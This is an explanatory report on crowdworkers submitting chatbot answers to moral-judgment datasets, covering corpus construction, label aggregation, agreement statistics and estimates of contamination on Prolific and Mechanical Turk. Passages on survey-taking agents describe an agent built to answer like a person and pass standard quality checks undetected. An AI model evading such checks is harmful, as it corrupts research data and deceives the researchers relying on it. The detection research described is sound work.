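# Chatbot use by crowdworkers and the replacement of human moral judgments with model output

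## How moral judgment datasets are made and where a model can enter

A moral norm corpus is a collection of situations, each paired with human judgments or rules about right and wrong. An entry can be as short as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". Researchers use these corpora to teach language models what people find acceptable, and to test how closely a model's verdicts match human ones. Most of the judgments come from crowdworkers, who are paid per task on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Volunteers and experts supply the rest. An annotator is anyone who labels, rates or writes data for a dataset, paid or not.

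This process assumes that people give the answers. That was a fairly safe assumption until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public and people could get a fluent moral opinion in seconds. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that workers used language models for a third to almost half of the summaries in a small Mechanical Turk test. Researchers have also deliberately used models to write situations or to judge them.

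### The human-made corpora

Four English-language corpora from 2020, all older than ChatGPT, show how the work went when people did it.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 "rules of thumb" that crowdworkers wrote about 104,000 one-line situations, which came from two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples, most of which crowdworkers wrote in the spring of 2020. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) combines 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly with 626,714 verdicts from the forum's readers. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) contains 12,000 seven-sentence stories in which a character reaches the same goal twice,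 once while following a norm and once while breaking it.

These corpora reuse one another's data. The norms in Moral Stories come from Social Chemistry 101, which took 30,000 of its situations from data that Lourie and colleagues had scraped. An entry written by a model would be copied into later corpora in the same way, and the people reusing it would have no particular reason to check it again.

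Forbes and colleagues put workers through a paid qualification with a quiz, then a staging pool where they read every rule a newcomer wrote. Afterwards, they spot-checked each batch. This left 137 workers, an average of roughly 2,100 rules each. But the checks tested whether a rule followed the guidelines. It had to contain a judgment and an action, make sense without the situation, and be neither too vague nor too specific. Chatbots are good at following such guidelines, so a vetted worker who switched to one could have submitted a couple of thousand rules without failing a check.

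### One item from start to finish

The first step in making a moral judgment dataset is to get a written description of each situation. A researcher may scrape it from a forum, or a worker may write it from a prompt. Either way, the writer decides which details the annotators will see. In an invented item about a guest who refuses a dish that a friend has cooked, a guest with an allergy is a different case from a guest who dislikes mushrooms.

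The researcher then posts the item on a platform, where five annotators each rate it, for example on the five-step scale that Forbes and colleagues use, from very bad (−2) through "expected/OK" (0) to very good (+2). Each may also write a rationale, a free-text reason for the judgment. Three annotators choose "bad" (−1). One explains that the friend spent an evening on the meal, and another that guests where she grew up take at least one bite. The other two choose "OK" (0) because they think nobody is obliged to eat.

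Now the researcher has to turn five answers into a reference label, the answer that will count as correct when somebody scores a model. The method matters a good deal here:

- A majority vote gives "bad", three to two.
- A mean gives −0.6, somewhere between "bad" and "OK".
- Hendrycks and colleagues had five workers relabel each example in most parts of ETHICS and kept it only if at least four agreed. Under that rule the dish drops out of the dataset.
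- Lourie and colleagues also name a winning verdict, but they publish the vote counts and ask models to predict the whole split. The dish would stay in, as three against two.

Model output can replace a human contribution at four points along this path.

| Step | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the situation | A researcher collects it or a worker writes it | A model composes it (a model-written scenario) |
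| Showing it to annotators | They see only the situation | They also see a model's verdict before giving their own, which can pull their judgment towards it (anchoring) |
| Answering | The annotator rates the act and writes a rationale | A crowdworker pastes the item into a chatbot and submits what comes back |
| Supplying the verdict | Votes from several people produce the reference label | A model's verdict takes their place (a model-made label) |

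Researchers decide whether to use model-written scenarios, show a suggested label or store a model's verdicts, and they can disclose these choices in the dataset paper. A worker who pastes an item into a chatbot normally tells nobody, so the paper may not report it.

A single chatbot answer can change the outcome. If one of the two annotators who would have answered "OK" asks a chatbot instead and submits its answer of "bad", the vote becomes four to one. The dish example then passes the four-of-five filter and enters the corpus as a clear case of bad behaviour, although the five people's own judgments were split three to two.

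### What a moral label is evidence of

If five annotators label a photograph of a wolf as a dog, a zoologist can overrule them. No expert has that authority over whether the guest did wrong in the case of the dish. A philosopher may hold that there is a fact about it, but dataset builders can only find that fact through human judgment, which is what they are collecting.

Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on samples from ETHICS and counted every departure from the reference label as an error. One item, "I deserve a new hotel room because the other one had one bug," is labeled "reasonable". GPT-4 called it unreasonable, an overreaction to a minor problem. Rodionov and colleagues thought GPT-4 might be right if the bug was a housefly and wrong if it was a bed bug, but the item doesn't specify the kind of bug. They also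 found that accuracy depended on how they worded the question. On the longer stories, which come from the same kind of Reddit forum as Scruples, accuracy was 60% when they asked whether the author was an "asshole" (the forum's own question) and 78% when they asked whether the author did the right or the wrong thing. The samples were small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that when people can reasonably disagree, there is often no single correct answer for a model to match. Yet 52 of the 69 evaluations of models' moral competence that they surveyed compared the model with some reference standard.

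A moral label is therefore best read as a record of how particular people answered a particular question. Forbes and colleagues describe their own corpus this way, limiting it to the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America. Interpreting such labels requires knowing who gave them. Of the 137 workers, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. When 50 workers annotated each of 400 rules, women, city dwellers and the better educated tended to expect more people to share a given judgment, though the effects were small but statistically significant. The public release omits the workers' demographics, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) relied on data that its research team had to request from the dataset's creators.

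Hendrycks and colleagues had English-speaking workers in India relabel the commonsense part of the ETHICS test set, and the Indian majority matched the existing labels 93.9% of the time. They suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than from values. But they had already steered workers away from divisive topics and thrown out scenarios on which annotators disagreed, so the figure describes easy cases, and there is little reason to expect the same agreement on contested ones.

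Replacing a person with a model affects moral data differently from factual data. A model that correctly names the animal in a photograph has completed the task, perhaps better than a tired worker would. A model that outputs "bad" as a moral judgment about a dish has guessed what some group of people would have answered. The guess may be good, but if it replaces their answers, the dataset no longer contains the information needed to check it.

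### Agreement between annotators

Researchers have no outside fact to check moral judgments against, so they measure whether annotators agree with one another. The crude measure is how often two annotators give the same answer. It is misleadingly high for datasets where most items have the same answer. If nearly every act in a corpus is wrong, two people who answer "wrong" without reading will agree nearly all the time.

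Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that actually occurs, D_o, with the disagreement one would expect if the same answers had landed on items at random, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means annotators disagree more than they would by chance. In an invented example, five annotators label each of four items "wrong" or "fine". All five call reading a friend's diary wrong and helping a friend move fine. They vote three to two that the dish is wrong, and three to two that arriving ten minutes late for dinner is fine.

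Five annotators form ten pairs on each of the four cases, which gives 40 pairs. No pairs disagree about the diary or the move, six disagree about the dish, and six disagree about the late arrival. So 12 of the 40 pairs disagree, and D_o is 0.30. The pooled answers are ten "wrong" and ten "fine", and two answers drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 100/190, so D_e is about 0.53. Alpha is roughly 0.43, although 70% of the pairs agree.

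Alpha also works with missing answers and any number of annotators, and on a rating scale it can give more weight to a disagreement between "bad" and "very good" than to one between "bad" and "OK". Cohen's kappa, another common measure, also corrects for chance agreement between two raters.

Alpha measures consistency, which is hard to interpret on moral questions whether it is high or low. A low value may mean that workers were careless or that people disagree about the moral question. To account for such disagreement, Lourie and colleagues estimated how well a model could do on their anecdotes if it knew exactly what share of readers would give each verdict. Its F1 score, a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, would be only about 0.71. The remaining gap comes from human disagreement, which no model could eliminate.

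High agreement can mean that annotators share a norm or that they pasted the item into the same chatbot. The second possibility hardly mattered in 2020. Some vetting methods would reward chatbot use. To screen Mechanical Turk workers for a companion set of 10,000 paired actions, Lourie and colleagues used software that scores each worker's reliability by how well they agree with the others. If enough workers used the same model, the software would rate them as reliable and mark down workers who judged the items themselves.

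### What a chatbot is worth to a worker

Crowdworkers are paid by the task, so they earn more per hour when they work faster. A worker who spends *s* unpaid minutes finding a task and *t* minutes completing it for *p* dollars earns 60*p* / (*t* + *s*) dollars per hour.

Veselovsky and colleagues paid $1 for a summary that they estimated would take four minutes, or $15 an hour. A worker who used a chatbot to finish in one minute would make $60 an hour, not counting time spent searching for tasks. If finding each task took two unpaid minutes, that worker would make $20 an hour, twice the $10 made by someone who wrote the summary unaided.

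In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) recorded 2,676 workers on 3.8 million tasks and found a median wage of about $2 an hour. Only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying requesters posted much more of the work. Some builders of moral datasets pay better, and Emelin and colleagues paid more than $15 an hour on average. Higher pay doesn't remove the incentive to rush, since at any piece rate a worker who goes twice as fast earns twice as much per hour. But it does give workers more to lose if they are disqualified, and Emelin and colleagues disqualified people who kept submitting poor stories after feedback.

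Whether using a chatbot pays off for a worker also depends on the task. Clicking "bad" on a five-step scale takes a few seconds, and copying the situation into a chatbot and reading the reply takes longer, so a worker who does this by hand loses money. The rules in Social Chemistry 101 average only ten words and are quick to type, but workers could write up to five per situation, each with a distinct idea. Thinking of several distinct ideas takes time, which a chatbot saves. On pay alone, then, one would expect model output to appear in rules, rationales and stories well before it appears in ratings. This applies only while workers paste by hand, because a browser agent that reads the page and clicks through the whole batch makes ratings just as easy to fake.

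## How often crowdworkers answer with chatbots

The contamination rate, *c*, is the share of supposedly human answers that a model produced. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 0% to 35%, and some results from Mechanical Turk are much higher.

Estimates vary partly because studies count different things. Suppose 100 workers each label ten dilemmas, and 20 of them ask a chatbot about one dilemma each. Then 20% of the workers have used a chatbot, but only 20 of the 1,000 labels came from one, so *c* is 2%. Many studies report the share of workers who used a chatbot, while someone building a dataset needs the share of answers that came from one.

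### Partial use, full delegation and spillover

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, distinguish three ways in which language models affect online studies:

- Partial mediation: a person takes the study but gets a model's help with some of it, such as translating a question, polishing a reply or suggesting an answer.
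- Full delegation: a person hands the whole study to an agent, a language model that operates a web browser and answers with little or no supervision.
- Spillover: people behave differently because chatbots exist, even if they don't use one in the study. A participant may trust a partner in an online game less because she suspects it's a chatbot, or write differently after months of reading chatbot prose.

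Some kinds of partial mediation matter much more for moral data than others. In the example of the guest who refuses a friend's dish, one worker might write her reason in Polish and have a chatbot translate it, while another asks the chatbot whether the guest did wrong and submits the reply. Only the second worker submitted a model's judgment. Sehgal and colleagues made roughly this distinction in their count. They included a submission if ChatGPT answered a question or materially added to the answer, and excluded it if ChatGPT only edited or translated what the person had already said.

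Spillover doesn't count toward *c*, because a person still gives the answer. So a corpus could contain no chatbot answers and still differ from what the same people would have written in 2020.

### An early estimate from Mechanical Turk

Veselovsky and colleagues borrowed their task from a 2019 study of how information gets lost as people summarize one another's summaries. Workers had to summarize a medical research abstract in about 100 words. The team picked the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so it probably attracts more chatbot use than most tasks. Around 1 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, 44 workers submitted 48 summaries, or 46 without the duplicates.

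The team first tried GPTZero, a commercial detector of model-written text, on ten summaries they had made with ChatGPT. It caught six, so they trained a classifier for this one task. Their examples of human text were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from the 2019 study, which workers wrote before ChatGPT existed. For model text, they gave ChatGPT the task instructions and had it write 320 summaries of the same abstracts. The classifier was right 99% of the time on summaries held back from training, and 97% of the time when the training data included nothing about the papers being summarized.

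The researchers then ran the classifier on the 46 new summaries. The classifier estimates the probability that a model wrote each text, and the researchers choose the cutoff for flagging it. With a cutoff of 50%, the classifier flagged 21 summaries (46%). With a cutoff of 98%, it flagged 15 (33%). The published range of 33 to 46% therefore reflects only the choice of cutoff. Sampling error adds more uncertainty because the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval is 20 to 45% for the 98% cutoff and 31 to 61% for the 50% cutoff.

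To check the classifier, the team used a script on the task page to record what workers typed and pasted. Five workers typed their whole summary, and the classifier labeled all five summaries as human. The other 41 summaries involved some pasting, which is weak evidence of chatbot use on its own because many workers pasted passages from the abstract and rearranged them. The team therefore measured the longest stretch of text that each of these summaries shared with its abstract. In 13 of them, it was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, which means the worker had pasted text from somewhere else. The classifier flagged 10 of those 13 under the strict cutoff.

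The overlap result is the more persuasive of the two checks, although a worker could also have pasted a summary she drafted herself in another program. Five typed summaries are too few to rule out false alarms, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still flag none of the five about one time in twenty.

### Correcting the count for detector errors

Every detector misses some chatbot answers and flags some human ones, so the share it flags isn't the contamination rate. A researcher can correct for this if she knows the detector's true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of chatbot answers it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of human answers it flags.

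If *c* is the share of chatbot answers in the data, then the share flagged is

flagged = c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR

Solving for *c* gives

c = (flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a detector with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05 flags 40% of a batch of answers. Then *c*, the share written with chatbots, is 0.35 / 0.90, or 39%, which is close to the raw figure. Short answers, such as one-sentence rationales, give a detector less text to judge. If its true positive rate falls to 0.60 and its false positive rate rises to 0.15, the same 40% implies that *c* is 0.25 / 0.45, or 56%. The raw figure is too low because the detector misses so many chatbot answers.

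The second estimate is also much less certain. With 46 answers, a flagged share of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in each direction, and the correction divides that margin by the gap between the two rates. The margin grows to 16 points with the good detector and 31 points with the weak one. With the weak detector, *c* could therefore be from about 24% to 87%, even if the researcher knows both rates exactly.

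False alarms become the main problem when few workers use chatbots. If *c* is 1%, the good detector flags 5.9% of answers, and about five in six of those come from people, so a researcher who deleted every flagged answer would mostly delete human judgments.

Correcting an estimate for classifier errors works only if the error rates measured in testing also hold for the text that workers submit. Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the ChatGPT summaries in its test data, so correcting their 46% estimate would barely change it if workers used ChatGPT in much the same way as the team did. If some workers used another model or rewrote the reply, the classifier would have missed more of their summaries.

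### Later estimates on Prolific

Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, looked for chatbot use in typing records rather than in how the text sounded. They added a keystroke-recording script to three Prolific studies with 928 participants between May and July 2025. The script flagged people who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer. The team then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final text by hand to see whether the person could have typed it. About 9% of participants submitted answers that looked outsourced, even though the studies included measures to deter this.

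The manual comparison is important because people paste for many reasons. In a Prolific pilot that Rilla and colleagues describe, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, but that figure shouldn't be read as the rate of chatbot use. Researchers can't tell from keystrokes where pasted text came from, or whether a worker read a chatbot's reply and retyped it. Asher and colleagues also found that the 9% outperformed the other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so screening out poor performers would not have removed them.

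Sehgal and colleagues measured chatbot use more directly. They collected the ChatGPT histories and Prolific submission records of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, then matched the timestamps to see what each worker had asked ChatGPT while a study was open. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. In 1.8% of them, the worker sent ChatGPT at least one message during the study. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in those exchanges. It classified 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% of the total, as containing such help. One of the researchers also coded a random 100 of the submissions during which workers had messaged ChatGPT, and his decisions matched the model's on 88.

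Of the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. Just 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The published figures imply that even these 21 people used ChatGPT on only about one submission in twenty. Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in use over the three years, although the models improved greatly in that time.

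The 1% estimate may be too high, because weekly ChatGPT users probably use it on studies more than other workers do. It may also be too low, because 76.5% of the 408 also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the team didn't collect those histories. People who rely heavily on chatbots in studies may also be unwilling to share their records. Sehgal and colleagues checked for this among the 767 people who had donated a ChatGPT history in an earlier study, and found that those who later shared their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't. But 2,884 workers had qualified for that earlier study, so the check left out most of the people who refused.

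Asking workers directly is cheaper, but they seem to underreport their chatbot use. Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. They asked a random subset whether they had ever used an AI tool to help with a study, and 11% said yes. The rest saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody had to admit to using AI. Only some lists included a statement about using AI on a study, and the difference in average count between the two kinds of list implied that 14% had done so, not significantly different from 11%. Yet about 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those people had used it on a study, as among the 408, the true figure would be above 40%. The 408 had more experience on Prolific than some of the people surveyed, which may explain part of the gap.

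Researchers have trouble noticing it as well. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Only 44 of the 100 had observed chatbot answers in their data. Among those with more than five years' experience the share was 60%, which suggests that some of the others had missed them. The commonest clues were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast completion, and only five of the 44 had used automated detection. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, about the same as for the rest. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using generative AI to fill in the survey about generative AI.)

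The platform also makes a large difference. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms and flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

### Whether autonomous agents answer at scale

Autonomous agents can complete online surveys from start to finish, and since 2025 researchers have disagreed about how often this happens on real platforms.

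Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. They used an automated check of each respondent's survey environment to detect agents. The check flagged 11 to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform. Even the Mechanical Turk cases probably weren't chatbots. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that the team ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon thinks the flagged responses came from the simple scripted bots that have been a problem in online surveys for decades.

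Prolific has a stake in this result. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the company funded the study, built the detector, and employs Gordon and one other author. In a test, the detector flagged all 125 surveys filled in by chatbots and none of the 124 filled in by people. But the researchers ran those chatbots themselves, and chatbots whose operators want to avoid detection may be harder to catch. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objected that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't released the detector.

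Westwood is the leading voice warning that chatbots are contaminating online surveys. In a 2025 article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* he presented an agent that answered survey questions much as a person would and passed standard quality checks, and he called language models a potential existential threat to online survey research. In 2026 he and Samuel Frederick wrote that contamination was already substantial. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues answer that he treats different problems as one. They accept that people commonly get a chatbot's help with a question, and that an agent can fill in a survey when somebody gives it the link. But they say neither fact shows that agents can hold accounts on a platform such as Prolific, which tracks each account's devices and behavior over time, and take study after study undetected. They also complain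 that Westwood withheld his code, and each side accuses the other of relying on evidence that nobody else can check. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal rejected their letter.

The best independent support for Westwood comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers developed tests that separated verified humans from three AI agents, then gave the tests to respondents on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. The failure rates were 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. If 2.4% is the false positive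 rate and the tests detect every agent, the correction formula gives rates of about 4%, 8% and 39%.

These estimates are still several times higher than Gordon and colleagues' figures, possibly because 2.4% is too low a false positive rate for online respondents. People who take a test in front of a researcher are likely to pay attention, while people at home may fail through carelessness. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, found something similar when he investigated Mechanical Turk accounts whose bad data other researchers had blamed on bots. He showed the account owners pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% of them gave the Indian name, such as brinjal for eggplant. His team then interviewed the holders of suspected bot accounts by video and found people, often with little English, who were trying to earn money.

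A similar argument took place over response times. Van der Stigchel and colleagues warned that odd timing patterns in one of their Prolific datasets might come from bots. Andrey Chetverikov replied, in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026), that unusual response times don't imply bots. The original team accepted the point in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), but they still think online studies are vulnerable to AI agents.

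Another result also points to a low rate on Prolific. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study with Prolific participants, cites a test by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check that only 17% of agent runs passed. Even if every respondent who failed was an agent, agents would have made up about 2.4% of that sample (0.02 / 0.83), assuming that any agents on Prolific were no better at the check than those in the test. The evidence suggests that agents are rare on Prolific for now, and that Mechanical Turk data is suspect whether the cause is agents, scripts or people. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

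### Chatbot use in moral annotation

No published study seems to have measured chatbot use among the annotators of a moral norm corpus using a detector with known error rates for that kind of text. The closest is a data-cleaning step in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), whose participants judged everyday dilemmas and could explain their answers. The researchers read 727 of the explanations and found 18 (2.5%) suspicious. They then pooled each participant's explanations and ran them through GPTZero. Of 1,542 participants, they removed 14 (0.9%) whose text was long and had a high AI probability, and kept seven others whose text was too short to look like a chatbot's.

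Both numbers are low, but neither measures how common chatbot use was. A reader who wrongly suspected one human explanation in forty would arrive at 2.5% even if nobody had used a chatbot. Removing only people who submitted long text misses anyone who asked a chatbot for a single sentence. The check also covered only the explanations, so it can't show whether anyone asked a chatbot which verdict to give.

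Without a direct measurement, the type of task is the best guide to how often workers use chatbots. Given the pay argument above, they probably use them more for writing rules, rationales and stories than for one-click ratings. The tasks also differ in what a researcher could detect afterwards.

| Task | What a chatbot saves | What a researcher could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rating an act on a scale | A few seconds at most, unless an agent does the clicking | Almost nothing in the answer itself |
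| Writing a one-sentence rationale | Some thinking and typing | A paste or missing keystrokes, but too little text for a reliable detector |
| Writing several rules of thumb | Most of the thinking | The same, plus similar rules from different workers |
| Writing a story or dilemma | Several minutes | Longer text, which gives a detector the most to work with |

Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, also puts text-rich tasks in the highest risk group. But in Sehgal and colleagues' data, 53% of the assisted submissions included help with a closed answer, such as a choice or a rating, and 58% included help with free text (some included both). Of the assisted submissions, 55% involved a subjective answer, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation, so workers don't use chatbots only for factual questions.

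Similar numbers of chatbot answers to closed and open questions could still mean different rates, because closed questions are probably far more common in online studies. In a hypothetical batch of 900 closed questions and 100 open ones, five chatbot answers of each kind would be 0.6% of the closed answers and 5% of the open ones. Sehgal and colleagues don't report how many questions of each type their workers faced, so readers can't calculate the two rates from their data. The data do show that some workers ask a chatbot even when they only have to click, perhaps because they are unsure of the answer. A moral dilemma that splits annotators three to two might prompt this.

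Contamination is also hardest to measure in ratings. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that most detectors need text and so don't suit multiple-choice labeling. A low detected rate for ratings may just reflect the lack of a suitable detector.

For rules and rationales written on Prolific, the keystroke study's 9% is probably a better guide to chatbot use than Sehgal and colleagues' 1%, which averages over every kind of study. The 9% is a share of participants, so the share of answers could be lower. For the same work on Mechanical Turk, the share could plausibly be a third or more. Any single corpus could be well above or below these figures, because a few heavy users account for most chatbot use and a small group of workers may write a whole corpus, as in Social Chemistry 101.

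## What chatbot-written answers do to moral data

How much a given share of chatbot answers distorts a dataset depends on how far those answers differ from the ones people would have given. If the two had the same average and variety, a dataset could be one-fifth chatbot output and its statistics would barely change. They often differ, which can shift the statistics in either direction.

### Mixing human and model ratings

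With a contamination rate of *c*, the average rating of an item in the dataset is

mean = (1 − c) × human mean + c × model mean

The spread is less obvious. Its usual measures are the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation (SD), which is the square root of the variance. For the mixed data,

variance = (1 − c) × human variance + c × model variance + c(1 − c) × (human mean − model mean)²

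The first two terms average the spread within each group. The last term adds the spread caused by the two groups being at different points on the scale, which remains even if everyone within each group agrees.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to rate two items that differ by one word, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). People gave an average of 2.60 (SD 2.19) to working on a campaign to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners, and −1.35 (SD 2.93) to working on one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the two campaigns almost the same rating, 3.86 (SD 0.11) and 3.81 (SD 0.07).

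Now suppose that a fifth of the raters paste the item into GPT-4o-mini and submit its rating. For the wrongfully convicted,

mean = 0.8 × 2.60 + 0.2 × 3.86 = 2.85

variance = 0.8 × 2.19² + 0.2 × 0.11² + 0.16 × 1.26² = 4.09, so the SD is 2.02

For the rightfully convicted,

mean = 0.8 × (−1.35) + 0.2 × 3.81 = −0.32

variance = 0.8 × 2.93² + 0.2 × 0.07² + 0.16 × 5.16² = 11.13, so the SD is 3.34

The same contamination makes people look more united about one campaign and more divided about the other. The table shows the same calculation for the rates in the previous section: 1% from the ChatGPT histories, 9% from the keystroke study and a third from the Mechanical Turk summaries. The last two come from writing tasks, so they are probably too high for one-click ratings.

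| Contamination rate | Wrongfully convicted: mean (SD) | Rightfully convicted: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 (2.19) | −1.35 (2.93) |
| 1% | 2.61 (2.18) | −1.30 (2.96) |
| 9% | 2.71 (2.12) | −0.89 (3.16) |
| 20% | 2.85 (2.02) | −0.32 (3.34) |
| 33% | 3.02 (1.89) | 0.37 (3.41) |

At a rate of 1%, neither item's average changes enough to matter. Above about 26%, the average rating for freeing rightfully convicted prisoners is positive, so the dataset would record as mildly ethical something that people on average consider wrong. The contrast between the two items also shrinks, from 3.95 points to 3.17 at a rate of 20%, because the model's fifth of the ratings barely differ between the two wordings. Hiring more annotators reduces random error but not the shift in the mean, which is always *c* times the gap between model and human ratings.

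The model's SDs come from ten repeated queries to one model. Workers would use several chatbots and phrase their questions differently, so their submissions would vary more, but this hardly matters. Even a model SD of 1 would give spreads of 2.07 and 3.37 at 20%. The choice of model matters much more. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one may well distinguish "wrongfully" from "rightfully". The results for the two items would then be more alike, and the problem would move to whichever items that model still answers differently from people.

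### What happens to agreement

The spread can grow or shrink, depending on how far the model's mean is from the human mean. If *c* is 0.2 and the model gives nearly the same rating every time, the spread grows when the two means are more than about 1.1 human SDs apart. GPT-4o-mini's mean is 0.6 SDs from the human mean for the wrongfully convicted and 1.8 for the rightfully convicted.

The same is true of Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement. For numerical ratings from many annotators, alpha is roughly 1 minus the ratio of the average variance within items to the variance of all the ratings pooled together. For example, a dataset might contain only two ordinary items: the campaign for the wrongfully convicted and a person who copies a classmate's answers in an exam. People rated the copying −2.24 (SD 1.71) and GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.80 (SD 0.17). Alpha is 0.60 for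 the human ratings and 0.68 with 20% contamination. If the campaign for the rightfully convicted replaces the exam item, alpha is 0.37 for the human ratings and 0.25 with contamination.

A researcher who saw the first dataset might conclude that her annotators were careful. From the second, she might conclude that the public is more divided over criminal justice than it is. People do disagree about that item (their SD is 2.93), but some of the extra disagreement would be between people and a chatbot.

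Chatbot use also affects filters based on agreement, such as the ETHICS rule that at least four of five workers must agree. Suppose 80% of people think an act is fine, the chatbot always answers "wrong", and each worker has a one-in-five chance of submitting the chatbot's answer. The act would pass the filter 47% of the time, down from 74% with human answers alone. If 60% of people call an act wrong and the chatbot also says "wrong", the pass rate rises from 42% to 53%. The filter therefore discards more clear cases where the chatbot disagrees with most people and keeps more contested cases where it sides with the majority.

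*ACORN* (2024), which had people and models rate explanations of commonsense reasoning, ran a similar test on real data. The researchers replaced a randomly chosen human rater with a model and recalculated alpha, averaging over 20 repetitions. They expected alpha to fall if the model departed from people's judgments, stay level if it fitted within their normal range, and rise if it also leaned towards the majority. Google's Gemma-2 lowered agreement on all but three criteria. These weren't moral judgments, but the test shows that replacing a person with a model doesn't always make raters look more consistent.

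Agreement on reasons follows a different pattern from agreement on ratings. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 items from ETHICS. For everyday acts they judged wrong, annotators also chose which of ten principles, such as harm, honesty or gratitude, explained the verdict. The researchers measured how much two annotators' choices overlapped, from 0 for no shared principles to 1 for identical lists. The average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.69 between two leading models, and 0.35 between a person and a model.

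These figures make it possible to estimate what would happen if workers submitted a model's reasons. Two randomly chosen answers are both human with probability (1 − c)², both from models with probability c², and otherwise mixed. At a contamination rate of 20%, the expected overlap is 0.41, and at a third it is 0.42, the same as with no contamination at all. The low overlap between people and models cancels the high overlap among models. Agreement on reasons would therefore hardly change until more than a third of them came from chatbots, although the principles behind them would have changed. (The 0.35 also includes some weaker open models, so the exact crossing point is rough.)

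### Homogenisation of written answers

Homogenisation is the loss of variety in answers when many people draw on the same model. The most direct evidence about crowdworkers comes from Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, who asked about 800 Prolific workers how they answer open-ended questions and promised that admitting to chatbot use wouldn't affect their eligibility for later studies. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, an account published by Stanford's business school, reports that about two-thirds had never used a chatbot for such questions, about a quarter sometimes did, and fewer than 10% very often did. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) gives the share of users as 34% of workers, not of answers.

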